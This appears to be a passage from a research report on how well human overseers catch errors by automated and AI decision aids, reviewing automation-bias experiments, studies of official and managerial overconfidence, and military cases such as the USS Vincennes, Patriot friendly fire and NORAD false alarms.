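In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in a simulated cockpit. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short flights. They steered with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The students knew that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges never did, so unlike the forecasters in Zurich, they had everything they needed to spot the errors.

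The table shows how many of the 100 events students handled correctly on average. When the aid gave no warning, any response counted as correct, even pressing the wrong button. Skitka does not give the figure of 6.0, but it follows from the other averages.

| The aid's advice | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| None | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
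| Wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice 65 per cent of the time, so they caught about 47 per cent of its twelve failures overall. A delegator who had tested students on the same events without the aid would have expected them to catch nearly every one.

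In the 1999 paper, students with the aid handled five more events correctly overall than students without it. They gained about eleven where the aid was right and lost about six on the twelve events where it failed. The aid would do more harm than good if a mistake on one of those twelve events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one where the aid was right. The paper's abstract stresses that students without the aid did better, which is true only of the twelve events where it failed.

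The students underestimated the aid, putting its reliability at about 82 per cent when it was right about 94 per cent of the time, so overrating it does not explain why they relied on it. Those who felt that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Skitka told Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) that people like to take shortcuts. The article also compares the aid to a teammate, since people tend to make less effort when they share a task. If an institution warns its overseers that a system is fallible, it may therefore change what they believe without changing how often they check the system's advice.

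Adding a second person also made no significant difference to either kind of error when Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The second student in each pair was not a dedicated monitor, because they also had to solve arithmetic problems, but real co-pilots have other duties too.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. A delegator who had only asked the pilots what they would do would have badly overestimated how often they would catch a false alarm.

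### Rare cases and fading skills

Skitka's students had practised the task minutes before they started, but people who oversee a system for years may get much less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this makes their job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest, including unusual failures, to the operator, who therefore rarely practises the skills those failures demand. Someone who once ran a chemical process smoothly by hand may overcorrect like a beginner after a long time monitoring it.

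Operators also lose their sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up this sense. An overseer who has to take over within seconds must act without it.

People find it hard to watch for rare failures. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators get the least experience of stepping in.

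Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, and she did not test her argument. Judging an AI's recommendations requires different skills from steadying a chemical process, and those skills may fade at a different rate. But her argument implies that a catch rate measured when a system is new, with overseers who recently did the work themselves, will probably overstate the share of errors that overseers catch a few years later.

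Operators sometimes rely too little on automation. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. In a study Bainbridge cited, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI oversee it better, using 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, the kind of identification that went wrong in two fatal accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003. They learned which features to look for and practised five times with feedback. They then classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each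 and some features partly or completely hidden.

After most answers, participants received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge, familiarity and experience into a measure of their background in AI. They estimated that people with the least background changed their answer 20 per cent of the time after advice from an AI. The figure was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They compared this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate their understanding of it.

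The differences are modest, and few participants had a strong background in AI. Only 25 answered both quiz questions about it correctly. The curve also counts every change of answer, including those where someone used the AI well by correcting a mistake after good advice. There is better evidence that knowledge helps among people who had done badly in practice. The share of their changes that were improvements rose with their background in AI, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

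Most participants could barely do the task on their own. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds (53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing), even though those rounds had no time limit and nothing was hidden. A person who is guessing has little basis for rejecting wrong advice, so it is hard to call accepting it a bias.

### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The comparison covered only AI advice given in the five easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.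 By the researchers' count, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds.

These percentages are easy to misread. The 3.9 per cent is 20 out of 516 rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, and only about half of that advice would have been wrong. In a separate analysis of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

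The 45 per cent also appears to be a share of all these rounds. If half of the advice was correct, the figure could not have gone much above 50 per cent. It seems to count every round in which someone kept their answer after correct advice, even if it already matched the advice. It therefore doesn't show that cadets refused nearly half of the good advice, or that the two groups were equally averse to AI.

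Nor does 8.3 per cent mean that cadets caught the other 91.7 per cent of the AI's errors. Some cadets would have misidentified the aircraft before the AI made the same mistake, so they had no reason to switch. For this task,

catch rate = share right before advice − share who then switch to the wrong answer

Cadets were right in 77 per cent of practice rounds and civilians in 52 per cent. If they were equally accurate in the easier rounds, the catch rate was about 69 per cent for cadets and 34 per cent for civilians. These figures are rough because practice had no time limit and accuracy may have changed afterwards. But they suggest that most of the AI's errors got through because people could not identify the aircraft themselves, rather than because the AI changed their minds.

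The gap in accuracy also makes it harder to explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often, because people who are unsure of their own answer have more reason to accept someone else's. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

The civilians also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when many more people had used AI chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. However, the cadets may have become cautious after seeing chatbots make mistakes, rather than through anything they learned at West Point. The civilians came from nine countries, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove military training made the difference.

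The cadets did respond sensibly to information about the adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Civilians hardly responded to the description of testing.

The experiment could measure only errors of commission. Participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice, so they could not catch a problem the AI failed to mention.

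### Soldiers who distrust AI advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments that tested a replica of a real AI targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

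In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI. More detailed information eliminated this gap. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations, but objects that legal scholars often assume, without testing it, that people will defer to AI targeting advice.

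The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers trust a recommendation more because a machine produced it, but it doesn't show that they oversee the machine well. If officers approved 95 per cent of the strikes that human analysts proposed and 85 per cent of those that an AI proposed, they would be averse to the AI by this measure but would still approve most of its recommendations.

A lower approval rate also doesn't show what share of bad strikes officers catch, since they may be rejecting good strikes too. To measure that share, researchers would have to include targets they knew were wrong and compare how often officers rejected those with how often they rejected sound ones.

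The effect of explanations is ambiguous for the same reason. According to the abstract, they encourage more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. If so, approvals should rise for good targets and fall for bad ones, whereas an equal rise for both would mean the explanations had only made people more comfortable with the system.

An Australian experiment did include wrong information from a supposed AI. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers twelve short video clips each. The trainees acted as gunners protecting a patrol and decided whether to shoot a person on the screen. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. In some clips the person had a weapon, and in others a camera or phone. Some clips had labels like those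 an AI might produce, either correct or incorrect, and others had none.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees relied on what they could see for themselves, perhaps because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer paper on the same experiments, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit this conclusion to fairly simple situations where people feel confident in what they see.

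That confidence was often misplaced. Based on the published estimates for the sharper video in the first set of clips, trainees made the right decision about 93 per cent of the time when the person carried a rifle, but about 29 per cent when the person carried a camera. This means they shot most of the people with cameras, and there is no clear sign that correct labels helped. When people ignore a system entirely, their catch rate is their own accuracy on the cases it gets wrong.

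The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Trainees had about a 70 per cent chance of making the right decision on a clip of average difficulty from the same set. Given the margin of error, correct labels could have changed this to anything between about 61 and 78 per cent.

Skitka's students also knew that their aid could be wrong, but they followed it most of the times it was wrong. The two groups may have differed because checking took the students more effort. The students had to look away from a demanding steering task to read a gauge, while the trainees had only one scene to watch, with the label next to the object it described.

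### Why the experiments differ from accounts of rubber-stamping

Press accounts of the war in Gaza describe soldiers who trusted AI far more than the Israeli participants did. A cyber and AI specialist told The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that Israel was not really using people to check whether its AI targets were legitimate. Other reports described approvals in as little as 20 seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. The press accounts and the experiments could both be accurate, because the conditions were so different.

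One difference between the experiments is workload. Skitka's students had to respond to an event every 40 seconds on average while steering, whereas participants in the aircraft and video experiments judged one case at a time. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI that finds 50 in a day. An officer who spent ten minutes on each of those 50 would need more than eight hours, but at 20 seconds each would need about 17 minutes. An officer with a long queue may approve recommendations quickly without particularly trusting AI.

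Time pressure can also have a different effect when people see the advice first. In the aircraft experiments, participants had only a few seconds to identify each plane, but they gave their own answer before the advice arrived, so they had something to compare it with. An officer who starts with the AI's recommendation and has little time may never form an independent opinion.

The experiments were also short. Participants judged ten aircraft or twelve clips, and the advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, so nobody could get used to a system that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Soldiers who have approved hundreds of sound recommendations could therefore catch a much smaller share of the errors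 than participants did in these experiments.

People may also be more careful when they know that researchers are watching, as a reader of Schneier's post suggested. The evidence from aviation is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who personally felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Participants in an experiment can also reject a strike without consequences, while a real officer may have to explain to a commander why a target escaped.

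Some rubber-stamping may come from an organisation's procedures rather than the overseer's judgment. Kahn and colleagues point out that an armed force's procedures could instruct staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who doubted the system might then approve its recommendations anyway. Testing that officer alone, without those procedures, would overestimate how many errors the organisation catches.

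These experiments also start with a case already in front of the overseer. Talbert (2026) warns in *The Triage Trap* that AI can determine which options reach a commander. If the software filters out a safer option, the commander may reject a bad strike and still never learn that the safer one existed. Skitka's students, by contrast, could at least look at the gauges when the aid missed something.

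## Studies of how officials, managers and traders judge risk and control

The cadets and trainee officers judged one aircraft or video clip at a time. More senior people decide whether an armed force or a bank adopts such a system, and they must predict how well the software and its overseers will work together. Researchers have studied how confident such people are and how much control they think they have, but have seldom asked them about automated systems.

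### National security officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey, conducted between 2015 and 2023, of 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were studying at four military colleges of the kind that colonels normally have to attend, and about a quarter were civilians. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Some officials answered in words instead of percentages.

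| Official's estimate that a statement was true | How often it was true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |

Even when officials gave a statement a 0 or 100 per cent chance of being true, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They had some knowledge, because the statements they rated more likely were true more often. But they were so overconfident that 68 per cent of them would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

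A career in national security doesn't seem to have made the officials less overconfident. When 775 online workers took the same survey as one class at the US National War College, they were about as overconfident as the officials. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, did much better, and events they considered 95 per cent likely happened about 85 per cent of the time. However, the volunteers answered different questions, and hard or surprising questions can make almost anyone look overconfident. The officials also had little reason to think long about a survey, so Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition, which is only one input to a real decision.

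Friedman also ran a randomized test of a training exercise that took two minutes on average. Before the survey, 689 officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident, saw a graph of the errors and learned that almost everyone would have done better by being less certain. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions.

Each answer's score was the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better and answering "50 per cent" every time gives 0.250. Trained officials averaged 0.274 and untrained ones 0.291, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a lot for two minutes of reading. But the trained officials still did worse on average than if they had answered "50 per cent" every time.

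Friedman estimates that 91 per cent of the improvement came from greater caution. The trained officials' answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50, compared with 28 for the untrained group. The training evidently did little to help officials tell true statements from false ones. General advice to be less certain would also harm people who are already too cautious, as Canadian intelligence analysts were in David Mandel and Alan Barnes's earlier study of 1,514 forecasts. Each official took the survey only once, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts.

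None of the questions asked officials how much control they had. But a delegator's belief that overseers will catch errors is also a judgment under uncertainty, and overconfidence could change the decision. Suppose the committee in the worked example of delegation is 90 per cent sure that overseers catch 90 per cent of errors, and thinks that otherwise they catch only 30 per cent. It should expect a catch rate of 84 per cent, which is above the break-even rate of 70 per cent. If the committee is as overconfident as the officials were when they were 90 per cent sure, the optimistic view has a 57 per cent chance of being right. The expected catch rate then falls to 64 per cent, below break-even, and the institution should not delegate.

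### Managers who expect to manage the risk

A delegator can also disregard a good estimate. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) drew on interviews and other studies of executives and concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of how likely an outcome is. Managers also distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling. In their view, a gambler accepts the odds, while a manager uses skill and information to improve them.

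Shapira's *Risk Taking*, based on a survey of seven hundred managers, describes executives who imagine scenarios instead of estimating probabilities. The need to stay in control and avoid particularly dangerous results strongly influenced their choices.

If a trial shows that reviewers miss three errors in ten, managers who think this way may expect to fix the problem after the launch. They could be right, because they can hire more reviewers, slow the system down or cancel the project, whereas Langer's lottery players could do nothabout the draw. But they would be wrong to count the improvement before anyone has made it. Interviews can't show how often managers make this mistake, because they record what managers believe about their skill and don't measure its results.

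Some of these habits can discourage delegation. Someone who thinks mainly about the worst outcome may refuse a system that could cause a disaster, however unlikely. March and Shapira also found that managers' decisions depend heavily on which performance targets they focus on. A manager who is behind on a cost target may think about how much the system saves, while one who has just survived a scandal may think about little except the system's errors.

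Managers also differ in what they mean by risk. *Managerial risk interpretations* put an open question about risk to 155 managers in oil and gas, commercial banking and software, and found that the mix of answers differed by industry. Findings about executives in general may therefore be a poor guide to how a particular bank or defence ministry will judge an AI system.

### Traders and a chart they could not move

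Only one of these studies, *Trading on illusions* (Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues, 2003), measured illusion of control directly. The researchers gave a computer task to 107 people at four investment banks in the City of London. According to Foulke (2014), writing for the investment firm Alpha Architect, the group consisted of 52 traders, 40 trader-managers and 15 senior managers, so about half had some responsibility for other people's risks.

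A Bloomberg column by Mark Gilbert, reproduced by De Palma (2007) in *Illusion of Control*, appears to describe the same task. A line on a chart moved up or down every half-second for 50 seconds. The researchers told traders that pressing the Z, X or C key might affect the line, but the keys had no effect. Afterwards, the traders said how much influence they had had. Some realised they had none, while others were convinced they had been in full control.

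Traders who claimed more influence tended to earn less and to get lower performance ratings from their managers. The passage Gilbert quotes reports a link with pay and desk profits but not with risk management or analytical ability, while other summaries say ratings for those two were also lower. If an illusion of control leads traders to take bad risks, their managers should have rated them lower on risk management.

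Even a clear correlation would not show that the illusion made these people worse traders. Someone who reads noisy data badly might see a pattern in the chart and also lose money in the market, without overestimating their own powers. A bad year might also make people more eager to feel in control. Pay and ratings are not independent evidence, since a manager who thinks highly of a trader will probably argue for a larger bonus. To establish the cause, researchers would have to reduce the illusion in some randomly chosen traders and compare their later results with those of the others.

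*Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* found that people often claim control when their actions happen to coincide with the outcomes, so some traders may have scored highly on the task just because the line rose after they pressed a key. Such luck would normally weaken a correlation rather than create one, though. The task also could not identify traders who underestimate their control, because nobody had any.

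### How a personal belief becomes an official assessment

An institution's estimate of how well a safeguard works usually starts with someone's judgment, often that of the team proposing the system, because they know it best. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that people tend to see their own project as unique and to forecast from their plans for it, neglecting the record of similar projects. A proposing team that does this will base its estimate on the trained, attentive reviewers in its plan rather than on how many errors reviewers caught at other institutions with similar plans.

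The wording of a form's questions could add to the error. In another of Friedman's experiments, half of the officials estimated the chance that a statement was true, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and half did the same for its opposite. The two average estimates should have added up to about 100 per cent, but they came to 110. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. If the same thing happens with safeguards, a team that would otherwise put the catch rate at 68 per cent might answer 73 per cent when asked what share of errors reviewers will catch. If asked what share they will miss, it might answer 37 per cent, which implies a catch rate of 63 per cent. With a break-even rate of 70 per cent, the team's decision would depend on which question it was asked.

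Some optimistic estimates are deliberate. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Delusions of Success*, objects that research on executives' optimism underrates the "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. Willman, Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2006), in *Noise trading and the management of operational risk*, describe a related theory that banks trade more than seems rational because traders may find it hard to justify doing nothing, so they trade even without a good reason. An outsider could mistake this for overconfidence. The distinction matters because two minutes of training might help a team that honestly overrates its reviewers, but not one that already knows its figure is too high.

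*What I Learned from Losing $200 Million*, a former bank trader's memoir in Nautilus, shows how hard it can be to separate sincere confidence in controlling a risk from an incentive to find it manageable. In 2008 the trader sold the Mexican government an option that insured two-thirds of the country's oil exports against a fall in price. He also designed the strategy for managing the risk and ran the worst-case test, which showed a loss of $30 million. The bank lost almost $200 million on the deal in October alone. The test had left out the effect of his own fuel oil sales, which were large enough to push down the price. He had expected the strategy to work, but admits he also had an incentive to get a result that supported the deal.

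Past success had made the trader more confident too. Success is weak evidence of control if the people who failed are no longer around. Suppose 1,000 managers each approve one risky system a year, every system has a 10 per cent chance of disaster whatever the manager does, and a disaster ends the manager's career. After ten years about 350 managers will remain, all with perfect records, and they will be the ones senior enough to approve the next system.

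An experiment by Helena Matute, described in Nautilus, suggests that acting often strengthens the impression of control. Participants gave a fictional medicine to some of 100 fictional patients, 80 per cent of whom recovered whether or not they received it. Slightly less than half of the participants with 30 doses thought the medicine worked, compared with more than two-thirds of those with 70. A manager who intervenes often may likewise take credit for results that would have been good anyway. It is less clear that institutions reward people who overestimate their control. In the London banks, at least, traders with a stronger illusion of control earned less, though the sample could not include anyone who had already lost their job because of such illusions.

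Near misses can mislead an institution about how many errors it catches, even when everyone records them honestly. Suppose a system makes 20 harmful errors in a year. Overseers stop ten of them, several only just in time, and two of the other ten are discovered later. The log then contains ten catches and two misses, which suggests a catch rate of 83 per cent, although the true rate is 50 per cent. The institution would get a more accurate estimate by checking a random sample of past decisions for unnoticed errors.

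The assessment may no longer mention the team's doubts by the time it reaches senior managers. The team might be only fairly sure that reviewers will notice errors, feel free to overrule the system and have enough time, but may still record on the form only that human review is in place. A law on human oversight may require no more than that.

Outside checks do not always correct this. Nautilus notes that the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two American mortgage companies, tested them regularly and declared them well capitalised until they failed in 2008. But when the Federal Reserve tested the largest American banks in 2009, it found several of them short of capital, including Bank of America, which was short by $33 billion. The government then provided the money. A test can therefore expose a weak safeguard if the scenario is severe enough and the tester can accept a bad result.

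The evidence for these steps is much thinner than the evidence that individuals are overconfident. Neither Friedman nor Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues compared a team's rating of its own safeguard with how the safeguard performed, or tested how institutions interpret near misses. The trader's loss and the failed mortgage companies were chosen as examples because they went wrong, so they can't show how often this happens. Willman and colleagues complained of a similar gap in research on financial markets, where scholars attributed collective behaviour to individual biases but generally did not explain how those biases produced it.

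### Whether groups correct the error

Most large institutions require several people to approve an important system. Averaging their estimates will help if they disagree. If three reviewers put the chance that oversight will work at 90, 80 and 20 per cent, the average is 63 per cent, which is far more cautious than the two higher estimates. If all three say 90 per cent, the average is also 90 per cent, and the extra reviewers have not improved the estimate.

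Group discussion can produce better or worse judgments than averaging individual ones. Friedman cites studies in which groups reduced individual biases, especially when members held diverse views and had new information to share. In other studies, groups reproduced their members' biases. Groups whose members already agree may become more extreme and silence anyone with an unusual view. A committee drawn from the departments that want an AI system is therefore a poor check on their optimism.

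Mixed committees may have their own drawback. According to a study of product development summarised by Social Science Space (2015), teams drawn from several departments make senior managers feel that their organisation is more supportive of risk-taking. A mixed team could then estimate the catch rate more accurately and still approve a riskier system, because its members feel that the organisation will support them.

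In practice, intelligence agencies vary in how well the confidence of their forecasts matches their accuracy. The Canadian analysts were underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. In a third study that Friedman cites, 99 forecasts by US analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. The analysts and questions differed too much to isolate the effect of working in a group, but the results show that an agency's finished work can avoid the extreme overconfidence found in Friedman's surveys.

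Institutions can find out which way they err only by tracking the accuracy of their judgments. American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their accuracy, arguing that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Every class that took Friedman's survey said this kind of feedback was new to them.

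## The record of automation in armed forces

For decades, armed forces have used machines to identify aircraft, warn of missiles and propose targets, and they usually investigate when something goes badly wrong. Their records show what overseers did with real weapons in real danger, which no experiment can. But hardly anyone writes up a crew's correct decisions, so two wrongful shootdowns could come from two hundred decisions or two hundred thousand. These cases can therefore show how control fails or succeeds, but not how often it does either.

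### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were defending the ship against an Iranian fighter. The Vincennes was one of the first ships to carry Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that Aegis worked correctly. Its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

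The captain had full power to hold fire, and the correct information was on board. But the ship was fighting Iranian boats at the same time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark a year earlier. According to the Navy's inquiry, the captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat. The inquiry suggested that crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The displays made this easier because they gave altitude as a number, so someone had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

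In this case the people made an error although the machine had not, and nothing in the arrangement corrected it. An institution that leaves a decision to people because the machine might be wrong should also consider how often people will be wrong when the machine is right.

Afterwards the Navy paid for years of research on how teams make decisions under stress, which led to better displays and training. But Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual which warned that the equipment for querying an aircraft's identity might not be working. The manual still instructed crews that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

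### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles. It can fire without human input, with an operator ready to stop it, but in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents it was in semi-automatic mode, which requires a person to approve the engagement, and a person did approve it.

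Kahn and colleagues trace the crews' trust in Patriot to doctrine, training and reputation. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, since a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgment. Patriot had also come out of the 1991 Gulf War with a reputation for success, but the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, later found strong evidence of a destroyed or disabled warhead in only about 9 per cent of the 1991 engagements.

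Operators also had little to check the classification against. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the plane's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the battery was still waiting for communications gear that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. The battery crew had a veto, but almost all their information came from the system they were supposed to be checking. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues wrote that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

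In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and technical failures, including problems with Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. It called for operators to be more involved. That will help only if operators have the time and independent information to question the system's output.

### Similar machines under different doctrines

Aegis and Patriot can do nearly the same things, so CSET used them to show how an organisation can change the way people rely on a machine.

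| | Navy's Aegis | Army's Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Can fire without human input | Yes, and a person can halt it | Yes, and a person can halt it |
| Preferred practice | Several sailors help identify each aircraft, even in automatic modes | Automatic engagement by default |
| Training | Equipment may fail, and sailors are responsible | Rote drills that encouraged fast reactions |
| Fatal error | The crew misread sound data | Crews accepted wrong classifications |

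Neither approach is clearly safer. The Navy's gives people a better chance of stopping a machine's mistake but also more chance to make their own, and the Army's reduces both chances. Suppose a crew that copies the machine would fire on one harmless aircraft in 1,000, and a crew under stress that ignores it would fire on one in 200. If the ship fires only when the machine and the crew both identify an enemy, and their mistakes are independent, it would fire on one in 200,000. Such a rule would have spared Flight 655. It might also have spared the Tornado, but only if the operators had been able to form their own judgment.

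Requiring both machine and crew to recognise an attacker before firing means that more real attackers will be missed. If each recognises 95 per cent of them and their errors are independent, both will recognise only about 90 per cent. The crew of the USS Stark never fired at the jet that attacked them or at its missiles, and 37 sailors died.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of doctrine, since ships and land batteries face different threats and each service had only one or two fatal errors. Manuals also record what an organisation wanted its crews to do, which may differ from what they did. But the Patriot crews' behaviour fits their doctrine and training, as well as the West Point experiment, in which cadets relied more on an adviser when told it had been extensively tested.

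### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missiles heading towards the United States and Canada, showed a large Soviet attack. A simulated attack intended for a test had got into the live warning computers. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radar stations that supply the warning system and found that none had detected anything.

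In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused another false warning. NORAD's computers constantly sent out test messages with zeros where the number of incoming missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers again checked the sensors and established that no missiles were coming.

The officers had actual control because they could consult sources that the fault had not affected. They could phone a radar station, so they did not need to reason better than the computer. NORAD later built a separate test centre so that exercises would no longer run on the live system, and engineers added checks to detect corrupted messages.

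NORAD is also a rare case where someone counted the uneventful decisions. A 1980 report to the Senate by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater found that officers had met about 150 times in 18 months to judge whether a possible attack was real. None of these meetings led to a launch. If they had been 150 independent tests of equal difficulty, they would show with 95 per cent confidence that officers judge correctly at least 98 per cent of the time, which still allows for up to two mistakes a year at the same rate of alarms. But most of the alarms were probably easy to dismiss. Only four led to a more serious conference, and four correct judgments in a row would show, with the same confidence, only that officers judge correctly at least 47 per cent of the time.

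The most famous override came three years later, on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Keating suggests that people have someone like Petrov in mind when they call for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons, an idea behind the 2024 joint statement by the United States and China.

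Petrov's decision shows that an overseer can overrule a convincing machine under extreme pressure, but it is weak evidence of how often overseers will. One success in one attempt is compatible with a catch rate as low as 5 per cent. Petrov later pointed out that the colleagues who might have been on duty were career soldiers, taught to follow orders. The historical record is also biased, because if an officer had accepted a false alarm and a nuclear war had followed, there might be nobody left to study it. However, Petrov was not the only safeguard, since senior officers and political leaders would still have had to decide what to do and might have doubted the warning too.

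Petrov's reasoning was not a reliable test either. He assumed that a real attack would be large, which led him to the right answer in 1983, but the same rule would have made NORAD's false alarm of 1979 look real, since those screens showed a large attack. The Soviet Union later had its system compare readings from a second kind of satellite, which was a better remedy than relying on another officer to make the right judgment. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date during the alarm. Officers who heard about this might reasonably conclude that overruling the computer would hurt their careers.

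### The F-16 that pulls itself up

Armed forces can also delegate too little. The US Air Force attributes about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground, often after becoming disoriented or blacking out in a hard turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is about a second and a half from becoming unavoidable, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

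Many pilots disliked the idea of a computer that could take over the controls, particularly when they were flying low on purpose. In response, the engineers made preventing collisions their third priority, after doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way. They set the system to act only after an alert pilot would have pulled up, and they let pilots override it. Test flights had shown by the late 1990s that the approach worked, but the Air Force did not begin fitting the system to F-16s until 2014. Money, older flight computers and pilots' resistance all contributed to the delay.

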